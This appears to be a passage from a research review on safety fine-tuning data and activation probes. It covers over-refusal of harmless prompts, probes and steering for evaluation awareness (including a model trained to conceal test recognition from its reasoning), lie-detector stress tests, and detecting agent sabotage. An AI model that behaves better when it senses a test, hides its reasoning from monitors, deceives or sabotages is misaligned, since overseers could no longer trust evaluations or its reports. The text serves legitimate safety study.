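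Another way to build benign examples is to use the misleading cues in the harmful ones. If many harmful training prompts ask for "a step-by-step guide", a model can learn to refuse whenever that harmless phrase appears. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) extracts such phrases from the harmful prompts and uses them to generate benign ones. In an experiment with Llama 2, training with these benign prompts led to far fewer refusals of harmless requests than training with Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and still made the model safer on harmful prompts. Alpaca's prompts were too unlike the harmful ones to correct the association between harmless phrases and refusal.

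Each benign training prompt also needs a helpful answer, and the usual way of getting one can discard the most useful prompts. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts with harmless requests written in the style of attempts to get around a model's safety training, such as role-play. The model being trained answers each prompt four times, and the method discards any prompt that the model refuses every time. An 8-billion-parameter model refused in 17.5% of its attempts, and the method kept 91% of the prompts.

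The model refused 9% of the prompts four times in a row. If every prompt had the same 17.5% chance of refusal, that figure would be only about 0.1%. The prompts it refused all four times account for about half of its refusals (9 of the 17.5 percentage points), yet none of them enters the training data. FakeHarm also drops prompts that the target model failed to answer. A developer could keep these prompts by having a person or a different model write the answers.

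### How a contrastive direction is made

A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer as it processes text. Many probes use a single direction in the space of activations. A developer usually obtains it in four steps:

1. Run the model on a set of positives and a set of negatives, and record the activation at one layer, often at the last token.
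2. Average the activations within each set.
3. Subtract the negative average from the positive average and scale the result to length one.
4. Score a new text by how far its activation extends along that direction.

If μ₊ and μ₋ are the two averages and a(x) is the activation for a text x, then

v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ and score(x) = a(x) · v

For steering, the developer adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs.

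A simplified model shows what else can enter v. Suppose each property k of a text adds a fixed vector dₖ to its activation. If a share pₖ of the positives and a share qₖ of the negatives have that property, then

μ₊ − μ₋ = Σₖ (pₖ − qₖ) dₖ

The weight of each property is p − q, the same difference that determined the accuracy of the metaphor rule for HYPO. Suppose all of the positives and none of the negatives are metaphors, while 20% of the positives and all of the negatives describe a visible scene. Metaphor then gets a weight of 1 and scene description a weight of −0.8, so a text can score highly partly because it doesn't describe a scene.

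Some probes use logistic regression instead of subtracting averages. Logistic regression can give less weight to an irrelevant property if the training data includes examples where that property and the target occur separately, but no fitting method can distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data.

### Steering with different literal sentences

In a side experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the image captions they had used as negatives with literal sentences from the same corpora as the figurative ones. The results show how much a direction can depend on its negatives. They tested both kinds of negative on up to six languages, using 100 Wikipedia sentences for each combination of language and figure of speech. The table gives the change in the percentage of outputs that contained the intended figure of speech, compared with no steering.

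| Figure of speech | Qwen3-8B, captions | Qwen3-8B, same corpus | Llama-3.1-8B, captions | Llama-3.1-8B, same corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphor | +5.8 | −1.8 | +4.8 | +6.0 |
| Irony | +2.3 | +13.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| Idiom | +4.5 | +7.8 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
| Sarcasm | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Average | +3.5 | +5.4 | +2.5 | +2.7 |

For Qwen3-8B, the new negatives removed the metaphor gain and raised the irony gain by 11 points. Each figure comes from about 600 outputs, so the −1.8 for metaphor could easily be chance, but the rise for irony is unlikely to be. Llama's results changed little, so neither set of negatives is better in general.

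With the caption-based directions, Qwen3-8B's average metaphor gain was about 25 points when it continued captions and 5.8 points when it continued Wikipedia text, so changing the prompts affected the gain more than changing the negatives did. In a further test on captions, directions made with negatives from the figurative datasets raised the metaphor rate from 33.7% to 65.3% when applied across languages. The vanished metaphor gain therefore doesn't show that the original direction contained only a difference between captions and other text.

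A control experiment suggests that much of what the caption-based directions captured was not specific to one figure of speech. For English and Chinese outputs, Liu and colleagues averaged the directions for the intended figure from other languages, which raised its frequency by 9.2 points. Averaging the directions for the other figures still raised it by 6.7 points, so nearly three quarters of the gain required no examples of the intended figure. Figurative language in general, or any other style that captions lack, could explain this.

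The experiments also used paraphrases, with 50 pairs per language written by a language model, such as "His words were daggers to her heart" and "His words deeply hurt her emotionally". A direction made from the English pairs raised the rate of metaphor in English outputs from 30% to 76%, compared with 66% for captions. In Chinese, paraphrases raised it from 49% to 86% and captions to 90%. The topic was nearly constant within each pair, so this is good evidence that the direction contained more than topic. However, the same language model wrote the pairs, helped to select them and judged the outputs, so its criteria for metaphor may have influenced all three steps.

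### Probes for recognising a test

Developers want to know whether a language model recognises when it is being tested, because it might then behave better than in ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built an activation direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differ in whether the model is talking to "a real user" or "an AI evaluator". At its best layer, this direction separated test prompts from user prompts with an AUC above .7 in all six models, and a random direction did not. But the user prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and the test prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, so the two classes also differed in source, which the comparison with a random direction doesn't control for.

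*Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compares its probes with simple rules based on prompt length or special tokens. This is a useful check, but a probe can beat those rules by using other formatting features, such as multiple-choice options.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose. The experiment used four sets of prompts:

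- benchmark questions in their usual format
- opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, as tests in a casual format
- real users' requests in their original form
- real users' requests that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions

The standard probe was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and original user requests, matched for length. The paired probe was trained on all four sets. The table shows the percentage of each set that each probe labelled as a test.

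| Probe | Benchmark questions | Casual tests | User requests | Reformatted user requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Paired | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had clearly learned to respond to format. Rewriting the user requests in a formal tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect, so the probe was not responding to formality.

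The paired probe's success is harder to interpret because Devbunova tested it on held-out examples from the same four sets, so it could have learned to recognise the sets themselves. The probe correctly labelled every opening line from a dialogue, though such lines often contain nothing to show that they belong to a test. It also labelled none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although they are tests. To find out whether the probe had learned to recognise a prompt's purpose, a developer would need to test it on new benchmarks and new user data in both formats.

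In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to classify Devbunova's prompts, and the best reached an AUC of only .622. Gemma-2-9B's AUC was .676 on ordinary conversation transcripts but .508 on these prompts. On another dataset, however, a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least .98 after a language model had rewritten them, even though the rewriting reduced Gemma's own accuracy from .575 to .338. The activations still contained information that the model's answers did not use. Because the rewrites preserved meaning, that information could have been the prompts' subject matter rather than an awareness of being tested.

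Steering provides stronger evidence that these directions affect the model's behavior. By steering Llama-3.1-8B along them, Nayan and colleagues raised or lowered the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions had no such effect. But a direction that influences a model's behavior can still be a poor detector.

In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test and to avoid mentioning the test in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each prompt that didn't depend on where the prompt came from. They then tried to predict the symbol with ten probes built on the original model. The best probe had a median AUC of .661 across four datasets. Its AUC reached .850 on one dataset, but using only the first word of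 each prompt gave .973 on the same dataset.

Heidari and colleagues took their 16 pairs from an earlier study. A direction from that study had a median AUC of .485, about the same as guessing. Yet steering towards the "test" end of that direction raised the frequency of the symbol on one safety benchmark from 5.0% to 40.8%.

The symbol is also an imperfect label. Without steering, it appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but rarely on most safety benchmarks, so it mainly marks prompts that look like exam questions. The probes may also have failed partly because training had changed the model's activations.

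Format could be a legitimate cue, depending on what the probe is meant to detect. For *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six models to explain how they recognised tests. Format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons given by models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, and about 60% for models near 12 billion. Such explanations don't always match what a model computes. But if a small model does recognise tests by their format, a probe that responds to format may correctly detect when the model classifies an input as a test, but not whether the input is one, so a developer needs different labels for those two purposes.

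### Probes for lies

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight existing probes that differed mainly in their training examples. They had three language models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once in a role such as a flat-earther. The assistant's answers were true and the role-played ones false, so the instructions alone revealed the label. For a second test, they placed both answers after the role-play instructions.

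A third test used true answers that violated the instructions and false answers that followed them. For example, the instructions might require square brackets, while the true answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and a false one as "[11]". The table gives AUCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe's training examples contrast | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
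| True statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest | .862 | .438 | .170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" after honest or deceptive answers | .901 | .328 | .141 |
| Truthful and dishonest answers in the same context | .906 | .901 | .032 |
| True and false statements | .899 | .885 | .105 |
| True and false statements, plus questions with instructions to answer wrongly | .980 | .976 | 1.000 |

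Two of the probes fell below chance when the instructions were the same. Training on pairs with a shared context prevented that drop, but not the failure on the third test. In the first four training sets, honesty coincided with doing what a model is supposed to do, and the probes apparently learned some of both.

The last row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues built. They also trained it on questions with instructions to answer wrongly, so that true answers were disobedient and false ones obedient. Its perfect score on the third test is therefore unsurprising. Its .976 on role-play is more informative because the training included no role-play, though role-play also sets truth against instructions. On another model, Gemma 4, an existing probe passed the obedience test and two similar tests but scored only .171 when the role-play instructions were the same, so at least one misleading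 cue remains unidentified.

Below-chance scores also provide an argument for probes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained a model to play a game in which it tells an ally a secret bit (0 or 1) and tells a rival the opposite. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of .006 for the true bit in conversations with rivals. For allies, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so the training data can't distinguish between them. For rivals they are opposites, so any score that ranks one correctly ranks the other backwards.

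A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations contained the information and the first probe failed because of its training examples. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so the better contrast may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, so the activations may just contain a copy of it.

Success on new topics is weaker evidence for a probe when the examples are still built the same way. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history, but all the lies followed the same template. Probes have also done well in more realistic conditions. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probes caught more sabotage by AI agents than a language model monitor did, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

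### Finding honest examples

Even a better contrast requires correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as honest or strategically deceptive. A model is strategically deceptive when it tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only be reacting to the name, and one playing a dishonest character may be following instructions. Some prompts also seem to change what the model believes, so an answer that looks like a lie may be sincere.

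A capable model that was strategically deceiving its developers could behave exactly like an honest one, so good behaviour can't prove that an example belongs in the honest, negative class. If deceptive examples were mislabelled as honest, no annotator could find them by reading the text.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around this, including looking for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues took that approach, sampling five answers to each question from the model as an ordinary assistant and keeping only the questions it answered correctly and consistently. This method works for simple facts but gives no examples of strategic deception.

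Researchers can also train models to lie, but *Did you lie?* (2026) presents evidence that such models may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Smith and colleagues suggest changing the situation and checking whether the answer changes as it would if the model were trying to deceive. For the model that answers Alice wrongly, a researcher could vary what Alice already knows. If the model gives the same wrong answer regardless, it is probably responding to the name, and the example should not count as strategic deception.
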